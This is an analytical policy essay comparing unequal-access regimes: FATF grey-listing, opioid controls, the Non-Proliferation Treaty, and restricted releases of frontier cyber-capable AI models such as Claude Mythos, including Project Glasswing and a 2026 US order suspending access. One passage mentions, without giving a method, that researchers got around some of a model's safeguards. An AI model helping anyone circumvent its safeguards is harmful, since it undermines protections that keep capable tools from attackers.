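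Both bodies have warned about the consequences for remittances, the money migrants send home. The companies that carry much of this money need bank accounts, and many of their transfers are small. The closest measurement covers all customer payments, not just remittances. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) describes this 2016 study by Collin, Cook and Soramaki, which used monthly records from the SWIFT payment network for 2004–14. After a country joined the grey list, the rest of the world sent it 7–10% fewer payments. Payments out of the country showed no consistent change. A weakening economy would probably have reduced both, so the pattern suggests that foreign banks had become more cautious.

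Kida and Paetzold's own study, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), measures a different kind of money: direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and loans. Countries join the list because their institutions already have problems, which might put investors off anyway. To account for this, the researchers assembled 2,842 candidate control variables, including interest rates, exchange rates, credit ratings and combinations of these. They used lasso, a form of regression that penalises complexity and so discards variables that add little.

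The method, double-selection lasso, has three steps. One lasso selects the variables that best predict capital inflows, and another selects those that best predict grey-listing. An ordinary regression then estimates the effect of grey-listing, controlling for the variables either lasso selected, lasting differences between countries, and changes from year to year. The second lasso matters because leaving out a variable strongly tied to grey-listing can distort the estimate, even if that variable predicts inflows only weakly.

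The main estimate covers 81 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, 28 of which were on the grey list at some point. Capital inflows fell by 7.6% of GDP around the time of listing (95% confidence interval about 4.6% to 10.5%). The study measures flows against quarterly GDP, so a country with an annual GDP of $40 billion would lose about $760 million in inflows a quarter.

The exact size of the fall is uncertain. The estimate ranged from 4.8% to 8.2%, depending on how many quarters around the listing the researchers counted. Only 0.7% of the observations came from listing periods, so a few unusual cases could have a large influence. Even with 2,842 variables, the researchers can't account for a corruption scandal that alarms FATF and investors at the same time. Banks' caution can't explain the whole fall, since private inflows from outside the banking sector fell slightly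 more than bank inflows. Some investors presumably use the list as a quick guide to risk.

Lagarda and Verastegui find a much smaller effect using newer data on 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed. Inflows fell by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, between a sixth and a third of the earlier estimate. For the same $40 billion economy, that is $130–260 million a quarter. The newer range is probably more reliable because it draws on more listings and several kinds of data, but earlier studies disagree widely, and some found no clear effect.

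The newer study also gives better evidence about the cause. FATF's evaluations take many months, so well-informed investors often know about a country's problems long before it joins the list. Yet inflows dropped by a further 1.2–1.4 percentage points of GDP at the official publication date. The researchers attribute this drop to automated compliance systems, in which many banks typically update country risk categories only when FATF publishes its list. The gatekeepers are responding to the new label, which changes the cost of serving a client even if nothing about the client has changed.

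Emerging and developing economies bore most of the decline. When a country left the list, inflows recovered only 40–70% of what they had lost, probably because rebuilding a correspondent relationship is expensive. A country's inflows may therefore stay lower even after it has fixed the weakness that put it on the list.

Grey-listing pressures governments to reform, but Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their results don't show whether it reduces money laundering. They also note that some business may move to informal transfer systems or cryptocurrencies, which are harder for authorities to monitor. If that happens, honest customers lose a service without any matching gain in safety.

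### Attempts to correct the incentives

International bodies have recognised both problems. According to *Towards opioid access without excess*, WHO's member states agreed in resolution 67.19 that preventing diversion of opioids shouldn't create insurmountable barriers to prescribing them. WHO had already published guidance on balanced policy in 2011, which it replaced with a new guideline in 2025. The new guideline is intended to help governments make controlled medicines available and affordable while minimising harm from non-medical use (WHO, 2025).

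The evidence that such guidance works is weak. Supply in poorer countries rose steeply after 2015, but incomes and health services also changed, and nobody has compared countries that followed the 2011 guidance with similar countries that didn't. Uganda's experience is encouraging, but it involved training, policing and manufacturing as well as policy. Guidance may not change what pharmacists do if they still face the same criminal penalties.

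In February 2025, FATF corrected its own standards by revising Recommendation 1, under which countries must match their controls to the risk. The revision puts more emphasis on proportionality and simplified checks. FATF (2025) presents it as a way to bring more people into the financial system, since about 1.4 billion still have no bank account. The BVI Financial Services Commission's explanation of the changes, *Revisions to Recommendation 1* (2025), says the new approach can allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower.

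Simpler checks lower *k*, but they wouldn't keep the account in the example above open. If the cost of checks fell from $30,000 to $5,000, the bank would still close the $40,000 account, because the threshold would be $55,000. If the checks stayed the same but regulators cut the penalty to $50 million for banks that had carried them out properly, the threshold would fall to $35,000 and the bank would keep the account. FATF's change will therefore probably help small clients only if national regulators also stop punishing banks that reasonably relied on simpler checks.

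It is too early to know whether they will. FATF's new round of country evaluations began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years, while Lagarda and Verastegui's data end in 2024. The new round also puts more weight on whether controls work in practice, and countries may find that harder to demonstrate. If this puts more countries on the grey list, banks could become more cautious just as FATF is asking for a proportionate approach.

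### When gatekeepers become over-cautious

The mechanism is strongest when the penalty doesn't shrink with the size of the client. If a bank's fine were a fixed multiple of the money it wrongly let through, a small account would carry only a small expected penalty. Checking costs that are fixed per client strengthen the mechanism too, and they may be higher for people who lack official documents. For the mechanism to work, the gatekeeper must also lose little from a wrongful refusal, as when patients go without morphine and the official who refused the shipment keeps the same salary.

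Whole countries lose access when a gatekeeper can't cheaply assess people individually and judges them by nationality or location instead. The gatekeeper then decides whether to serve a country based on the total profit it makes there, so it drops small and poor markets first. The harm is greatest where the people it refuses have no other supplier.

Identity checks and country blocks for AI services could meet all these conditions, since a developer might earn only a few dollars from a user whose misuse could cost it a fortune. But the case for caution is stronger than in banking, because someone with a cheap subscription to a sufficiently dangerous model might do as much harm as someone with an expensive one, while a small bank account can be used to launder only a limited amount of money.

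## The nuclear treaty and its two classes of states

On paper, the 1961 drug convention gives all its parties the same duties, and the inequality comes mostly from how people apply them. The text of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is itself unequal, because it forbids nuclear weapons to all its parties except five. Almost every country has still joined, including many that call the treaty unfair.

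### The bargain of 1968

The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal, would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. By the end of 1964, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons. The NPT's negotiators took those five arsenals as given and tried to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

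Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. No country can qualify later, however responsibly it behaves. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons.

Under Article II, all other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, or to seek help to make them. Article III obliges them to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though each later volunteered some civilian sites for inspection.

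In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Countries that can help others develop it commit to doing so, particularly in poorer regions. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

| Duty | Who bears it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Have no nuclear weapons (Article II) | Everyone except the five | On joining |
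| Accept inspections (Article III) | Everyone except the five | Agreement in force within 18 months of the start of talks, which must begin promptly |
| Help others with peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV) | Countries able to help | No amount or date |
| Negotiate on disarmament (Article VI) | All parties | No date for a result |

Part of this difference is practical. A country without nuclear weapons can keep its promise immediately by carrying on as before, and inspectors can check that it does. Disarmament requires rivals to agree on numbers, timing and inspections, so none of the five could guarantee a result alone. But that doesn't explain why the treaty sets no dates for even modest steps, such as ending nuclear tests. The more likely reason is that the two superpowers had more bargaining power, since a treaty without them would have been worth little.

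The ranking is also very hard to change. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs a majority of the parties that includes all five nuclear-weapon states, so any one of them can block it. The other countries did win one important concession in 1968. The superpowers wanted a permanent treaty but had to accept a term of 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend it.

### Supplier controls and the exception for India

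India, which never signed the NPT, used plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on conditions for selling nuclear materials and equipment. The group was especially reluctant to spread the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, because the plants that use it can make either reactor fuel or material for bombs.

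The safety case for these controls was strong, but they narrowed the promise in Article IV. A country that had renounced weapons could still buy a reactor, but might have to depend on foreign suppliers for the fuel. The supplier countries set the conditions of sale among themselves, without giving most of the buyers a vote.

In 1995 the treaty's members backed a stricter rule, under which suppliers would sell only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. According to *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020), India and Pakistan had been trying to avoid this condition, and many suppliers ignored it after the United States moved in 2005 to expand nuclear cooperation with India. The Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India a formal waiver in 2008. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspection, but it kept its weapons, and its military facilities stayed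 closed to inspectors.

The waiver brought India closer to equality with the five. It also treated India better than countries such as Brazil and Egypt, which had given up the option of nuclear weapons to get the same trade. Pakistan, the other country that had resisted the condition, got no waiver. Supporters could point to the extra reactors under inspection, but the decision suggested that a large market and good relations with Washington could be worth more than a record of following the treaty's rules.

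### The permanent extension of 1995

When the 25 years ran out, the United States and its allies campaigned for a permanent and unconditional extension. Indonesia wanted renewable periods of 25 years, and Venezuela proposed extending the treaty for five years. The Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* describes a legal analysis that set out a rolling extension, under which the treaty would continue from one period to the next only if the parties voted for it. With 25-year periods, the parties would have voted in 2020 and 2045.

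The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group that followed the conference, reported that many non-nuclear states saw the five-yearly reviews and periodic votes on extending the treaty as their only leverage over the nuclear powers. American officials lobbied hard for permanent extension, which took away the votes. Shortly before the conference, for instance, the Secretary of State mentioned the American aid package that had saved the economy of Mexico, a leading critic, from collapse.

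The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, as part of a package. In return, according to Kimball and Rydell, the other countries got stronger reviews, a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and a programme that included finishing a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Countries signed a test ban that year, but it has still not entered into force. The package did not allow the non-nuclear states to penalise the five nuclear states for doing nothing.

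But the lost leverage was probably weaker than it looked. A country that voted to end the treaty would have released its neighbours from inspection too. Egypt could hardly have threatened Washington with the treaty's collapse without accepting a greater risk of new nuclear powers in the Middle East. A threat to extend the treaty for only a few years would have done less harm to the countries making it if they had carried it out, and it might have won some disarmament steps with deadlines.

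Nuclear arsenals have shrunk since the mid-1980s, when they held roughly 70,000 warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that 12,241 remained in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). About 90% of these are American or Russian. Much of the reduction came from agreements between those two countries and the end of the Cold War, so it is hard to say how much Article VI contributed. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' arsenals, expired in February 2026.

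In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members, with no exception for a privileged class. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so for now the treaty binds mainly countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. It can only put reputational pressure on the nuclear-armed states.

### The 2026 review conference

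The review process that non-nuclear states received in exchange for agreeing to make the treaty permanent has now failed three times in a row. The parties last agreed on a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). In May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, didn't put his draft forward for adoption. The next review will be in 2031.

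The immediate obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

By then the draft placed few demands on the nuclear powers. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists passages cut since the first version, including criticism of growing arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't imply indefinite possession of the weapons. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments.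 A large majority of countries managed to keep the passage supporting the test ban.

Commentators disagree about why the conference failed. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) attributes the deadlock to a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five powers' resistance to serious talks about disarmament. Goodman is probably right about why there was no document, since the United States said it would have accepted the final draft. But the draft's content matters more than the deadlock for judging the treaty's fairness, because even if Iran had accepted it too, the non-nuclear states would have received almost no new disarmament commitments.

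### Technical cooperation and the cost of inspections

The most visible compensation under the treaty is the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides equipment, training and experts in fields such as cancer treatment, food safety and water management. The programme had €135.4 million in 2024 and €1.11 billion over the ten years from 2015, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). The 2024 sum is about two cents per person in low- and middle-income countries. The ten-year total is less than the cost of one large reactor, which is typically several billion euros.

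The five nuclear-weapon states pay for only part of this. Most of the money comes from a fund with a 2024 target of €96 million, and each country's share broadly follows its income. The five states' shares total 49.8%. Japan's share was €7.4 million, compared with about €4 million each for Britain and France, and South Korea's was larger than Russia's. As a group, the countries that renounced nuclear weapons therefore finance nearly half of their own compensation.

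Middle-income countries receive a significant part of the help. In 2024 the IAEA charged Belarus €147,126 and Brazil €100,678 towards the cost of their participation, compared with €76,391 for Botswana. These charges are only a rough guide to who benefits, but they suggest that much of the help goes to countries with hospitals and laboratories that can use it.

Payments to the fund are voluntary, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024). Of the agency's 177 members in 2024, 50 paid nothing that year, including Spain, whose share was nearly €2 million. The fund still received 95% of its target because most of the largest contributors paid all or nearly all of their shares.

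Inspections have firmer funding than technical cooperation because they draw on the IAEA's regular budget, to which members must contribute. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million to verification for 2026, or 39% of the operational regular budget, and lists an expected €129.1 million for technical cooperation. Rich countries also cover most of the regular budget, so poor countries don't bear most of the financial cost of inspections. Inspected countries do bear other burdens, such as staff time and the risk of exposing commercial secrets, which the five nuclear-weapon states largely escape.

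### Status, security and prosperity

Giving up nuclear weapons does not seem to have made Japan, Germany or South Korea poorer. All three became rich and built large nuclear power industries. South Korea gets roughly 30% of its electricity from nuclear plants and has built reactors for the United Arab Emirates. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, but by its own choice. North Korea and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and are still poor.

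These three countries had advantages that others lacked, including American military protection and access to Western markets, so their success doesn't prove that the treaty harmed no country. But it's hard to see how renouncing nuclear weapons would keep a country poor. Weapons programmes use up money and engineers, and for most poor countries the main obstacle to nuclear power was the price of a reactor. The treaty's effect on income was probably small, and for many countries it may have been positive.

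The loss of security is harder to dismiss. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, so keeping them might not have protected it. Iran is also a disputed case. Two nuclear-armed states attacked its nuclear facilities while they were under IAEA safeguards, but the agency's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement.

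Security is also unequal among the non-nuclear states. Japan, Germany and South Korea can rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, while most African and Latin American countries have no such guarantee. But a country that depends on an ally for its survival can't easily oppose that ally on other matters. Japan, Germany and South Korea therefore have less freedom of action than most nuclear-armed states, even though they are richer.

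### Fewer nuclear states

The main defence of the treaty is that it made everyone safer. In 1968 the US Atomic Energy Commission thought that the world might come to have twenty or more nuclear-armed states, as Thomas Graham, a lawyer at the US arms control agency, later recalled. There are nine today. With *n* nuclear-armed states, the number of pairs that could fight a nuclear war is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

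which gives 36 pairs for nine states and 190 for twenty. Most pairs have no quarrel, so the risk wouldn't rise in the same proportion. But each new arsenal also adds opportunities for theft, accidents and false alarms.

Non-nuclear states share this benefit. A small country that could never win a nuclear arms race gains a lot if inspectors can show that its larger neighbour isn't starting one. This probably best explains why so many countries that resent the treaty stay in it.

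The strongest countries may gain even more from the treaty. The United States has the world's most powerful conventional forces, and few things other than a nuclear weapon could stop it from using them against a smaller opponent. By the test in the first section, non-nuclear states can therefore be better off under the treaty and still fall further behind the United States in power.

The treaty is not the only reason so few states have nuclear weapons. American alliances reduced the need for them, and pressure from Washington and Moscow discouraged states from seeking them. Some scholars, most famously Kenneth Waltz, have argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons could make war less likely, because nuclear-armed states would be afraid to fight each other. That argument makes the strong assumption that every new nuclear government could control its weapons in a crisis.

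### An NPT for AI

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has cited the IAEA as a guiding example for an international AI institution, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for a regulator on the same scale, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). But an inspectorate doesn't require two classes of states. The IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before the NPT, and an AI agency could inspect the leading countries as strictly as the rest.

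A treaty that copied the NPT itself would go much further. Countries that had already trained the most capable models could keep developing them. The others would renounce such models, open their data centres to inspection and receive approved AI services in return.

AI Frontiers' first objection is that AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear technology matters most as a weapon and supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Japan could forgo nuclear weapons and still have cars, electronics and nuclear power, but a country that gave up advanced AI might lose ground in all its industries at once. The article doesn't estimate the lost growth, but it could be large.

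Suppose a country's economy would grow by 3% a year with advanced AI and 2% without it. After ten years without AI, its income would be about 9% lower than with it, and the loss over the decade would average about 5% a year. Suppose also that the treaty cut from 10% to 2% the chance of a disaster that would halve the country's income throughout the decade. This protection would be worth 4% of income, less than the 5% lost by going without AI, so the country would be better off refusing the treaty.

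The result changes if the treaty withholds only the newest systems. If the country received each advance a year late, its income would stay about 1% below its potential, and the same protection would be well worth the lost income. The growth objection is strongest against a permanent and broad denial of AI, and much weaker against a short delay. But even a short delay would leave the country dependent on whoever decided when to release each system.

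AI Frontiers also doubts that anyone could enforce such a treaty. Bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce, while anyone can copy a trained model. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, but according to the article, China will replicate them in time. The Epoch AI figures in the first section show Huawei still far behind Nvidia, which suggests that chip controls can work for years, but they also suggest that smuggling may have weakened those controls considerably. A poorly enforced treaty could be the least fair kind, since it would deny AI to countries that complied while countries that smuggled chips went ahead.

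The article's claim that AI isn't a weapon at all is less convincing now, because a model as good at finding security flaws as Mythos is close enough to a weapon to justify some restrictions. But most uses of such a model are still civilian, so this barely weakens the objection about growth.

Drawing the line between the two classes would also be harder for AI. A nuclear test is unmistakable, so the NPT's cut-off date left little doubt about which states belonged in which class. AI improves gradually, as the article points out. A limit on training compute would soon be out of date, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it. Somebody would have to keep moving the line, and if the leading countries had the veto that the NPT gives the five nuclear-weapon states, they could move it to suit themselves.

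## Restricting who may use the most capable AI systems

Restricting access to AI creates two classes, as the NPT does, but the NPT divides countries by a fixed date in 1967, while an AI developer draws its own line and can move it at any time. When the developer tests a new model before release and decides that one of its abilities is too dangerous for the public, it gives the model to users it has vetted, usually those who could do the most good with it. Everyone else gets a weaker model, or the same model with filters that block requests on the dangerous subject. The developer may admit more users later, as its filters improve or rival models catch up.

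A model such as Mythos is as useful for defence as for attack, so an organisation that isn't allowed to use it lacks the best protection against the danger that led to the restriction.

### How a gap in protection opens

Suppose vetted defenders get a model at month 0 and finish repairing the flaws it finds at month 4. Attackers get a similar model at month 6, two months after those repairs are done. An excluded organisation gets access only at month 6 and also needs four months for repairs, so attackers can exploit its flaws until month 10.

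If an organisation gets access at month *D* and needs *P* months to patch, and attackers gain the capability at month *A*, the organisation is exposed for this many months:

$$E = \max(0,\ D + P - A)$$

The excluded organisation is exposed for 6 + 4 − 6 = 4 months. It would have needed access by month 2 to avoid exposure.

If the system were released to everyone at month 0, including attackers, both organisations would be exposed for four months. Restricting access spares the vetted organisation completely but only delays the other's four months of exposure. The gap between them grows from zero to four months, although the excluded organisation is no worse off than it would have been under a general release.

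| Case | Vetted organisation exposed | Excluded organisation exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model at month 0 | Months 0–4 | Months 0–4 |
| Attackers and excluded organisation get it at month 6 | Never | Months 6–10 |
| Excluded organisation gets it at month 2, attackers at month 6 | Never | Never |
| Attackers get it at month 3, excluded organisation at month 6 | Months 3–4 | Months 3–10 |

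In the last case, which could arise if someone stole the model, the excluded organisation is exposed for seven months and would have been better off with an open release. This happens whenever *D* is larger than *A*. The case for a restricted release therefore depends heavily on whether the developer gives ordinary defenders access before attackers catch up. The calculation may also slightly overstate the benefit of restriction, since attackers who find the best-known targets already patched could turn to everyone else.

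### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched the largest test of this approach so far, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. About 50 partners, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, got access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. By 22 May they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

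On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many worked in fields the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

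Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the company's reasons for restricting access. As far as Anthropic knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. It expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. Anthropic chose partners for their reach, estimating that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 partners were at most 0.1% of that number.

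Outsiders can't easily check claims about a model they can't use. Britain's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos Preview and found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. The number of flaws that partners later found is less certain. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) says this figure comes from a survey of only some partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the true number is higher.

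Anthropic widened access in stages. On 9 June it released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the public, passed most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, while Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, had no such filter on cybersecurity. In August the company let its business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a separate product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers can't steer the model towards an attack because they receive only a list of flaws and suggested patches.

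In October the company merged Glasswing into a programme with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but longer because of high demand |
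| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

The lowest tier is fairly open, since a freelance researcher with a paid subscription and a passport can apply. To qualify for the middle tier, a small security-testing firm without an industry accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with recognised certificates and evidence of recent work. Such fixed costs burden small firms, though they are probably modest for a firm that already does this work.

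Anthropic reviews every application for the top tier together with the US government, so a Brazilian grid operator that wants top-tier access to test its own control systems needs a foreign government's cooperation. Anthropic says most such operators can manage with Defense Access. Existing Glasswing members moved to the top tier without a new review for the models they already used. In late November, the company opened a newer version to verified American public bodies on a government cloud service, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

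These dates fit the timeline above reasonably well. Business customers could scan their code from about 4.5 months after April, and other verified defenders could apply from October (month 6). Anthropic forecast that other companies would have similar models sometime between months 8 and 14. Defenders who were admitted in October and needed four months to patch would be exposed for two months if those models arrived in month 8, and not at all if they arrived in month 14. Organisations that never apply, or have nobody to run the tools, do not benefit from the early access.

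### Exposure outside the programme

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) warned that most governments, central banks and organisations could come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity. It also argued that officials without access lack the information to prepare for a crisis. The article appeared a day after the June expansion but described only the original group, so it somewhat overstates the exclusion. Even after the expansion, most countries had no partner in the programme. Indian organisations, for example, had discussed access to Mythos Preview but hadn't received it by mid-June, according to The Indian Express.

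Restricting access also gives commercial power to those who decide who gets it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. A security firm with better staff may still lose customers to one that got access earlier.

Before any of these models existed, the International Monetary Fund's Global Financial Stability Report of April 2024 found that cybersecurity protection was often inadequate, especially in emerging and developing economies. In its survey of central banks and supervisors, only about half of the countries had a cybersecurity strategy for the financial sector or dedicated regulations. A bank in such a country may get the model late and also patch slowly. If it needs eight months to patch instead of the four in the original example,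 it is exposed for twice as long as the other excluded organisation.

Anthropic replies that fixing shared software also protects people outside the programme. Its best example is wolfSSL, an open-source library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that could have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, so anyone in any country with an updated device benefits without applying to the programme.

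Suppose an excluded hospital's systems contain 100 serious flaws, 80 of them in software from vendors in the programme and 20 in its own code. The vendors release their patches by month 4. If the hospital installs them within a month, it fixes 80 flaws before attackers gain the capability, and the other 20 remain open until month 10. If it takes six months to install them, all 100 remain open until month 10. Until the hospital installs the patches, its systems may even become easier to attack, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what the vendor fixed.

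The benefit also depends on how fast maintainers can work. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. The number patched should have risen since, because most reports were recent and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

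In October 2026, researchers using an OpenAI model found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. An attacker could use it to take control of the computer behind any site that hadn't installed the fix. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *The Hackening* that an agreement to keep the fix secret broke down more than six hours before the planned release. A large company has staff who can react to that overnight, while a small shop may not hear about it for weeks.

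Installing updates quickly also carries risks. After four major American systems failed within six days in November, the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth argued that AI was helping attackers exploit flaws faster than software makers could fix them. NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week* quotes her as saying that faulty updates seemed to have caused most of the failures, and that the rush to patch makes such mistakes more likely. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that the country was under systemic attack (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'This, I'm sorry to say, is just the opening chapter'*). The outages are therefore poor evidence that attackers have caught up, but they show why a hospital might hesitate to install every patch on the day it comes out.

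The reply is therefore right about much of the risk. It is weakest for organisations that write their own software or can't update quickly, many of which are in poorer countries.

### The order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Stanciuc, in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026), writes that it was by several accounts the first export control on specific AI models. Earlier controls covered chips and other hardware.

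The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore shut off both models for everyone in the world, including Americans, even though the order formally applied only to foreigners.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and that less capable public models could do the same work. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem. Still, a recall without detailed written reasons is hard to challenge, and foreign users had no standing to do so.

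The shutdown ended in stages. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after almost three weeks. Glasswing's international partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

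Even the shutdown affected users unequally. According to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept their access to the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA lost its access. Reports that ENISA had been given access were less than three weeks old.

Anthropic trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The order has ended, but users of the public version still have more of their harmless requests blocked, whereas vetted users of Mythos 5 have a model without those filters.

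The greater harm may be to trust. Nineteen days without a model is a nuisance for most companies, but foreign hospitals and ministries now know that an American official can switch off, within hours, a system they rely on. They might reasonably choose a weaker model that nobody can withdraw.

### Export controls on AI chips

Governments can also restrict access to AI by controlling sales of the chips it runs on. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Britain and Germany, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Everyone else, including India, Poland, Switzerland and Brazil, faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country up to 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies.

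The cap was meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, so most of the countries under it were not the target. Each country's allowance was about a quarter of what the American company xAI had in one Memphis data centre in 2025. Approved American cloud companies could build beyond the national cap, as long as no middle-tier country held more than 7% of a company's AI computing power. A country that wanted a lot of compute would therefore have had to rent much of it from foreign firms.

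The cap would hardly have mattered to the poorest countries. At roughly $30,000 a chip, 50,000 chips cost $1.5 billion, which few of them could have afforded. The cap would have mattered more to countries such as India. According to an article in The Wire by the entrepreneur and columnist Pravin Kaushal, India's government offers over 38,000 processors on a public portal. That is below the cap, but private data centres would have counted towards it too.

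The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply. This removed the cap on countries such as Switzerland and India. Rules from 2022 and 2023 still require exporters to get a licence to sell advanced chips to China and about forty other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales of some stronger chips to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal.

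The published cap was harsh, but it was the same for Brazil as for Switzerland. Licensing replaces it with negotiation, and some countries have much more to offer than others. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, countries that had promised large investments in the United States. A poorer country in the same licensing group has little to bargain with.

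### Open-weight models as an equaliser

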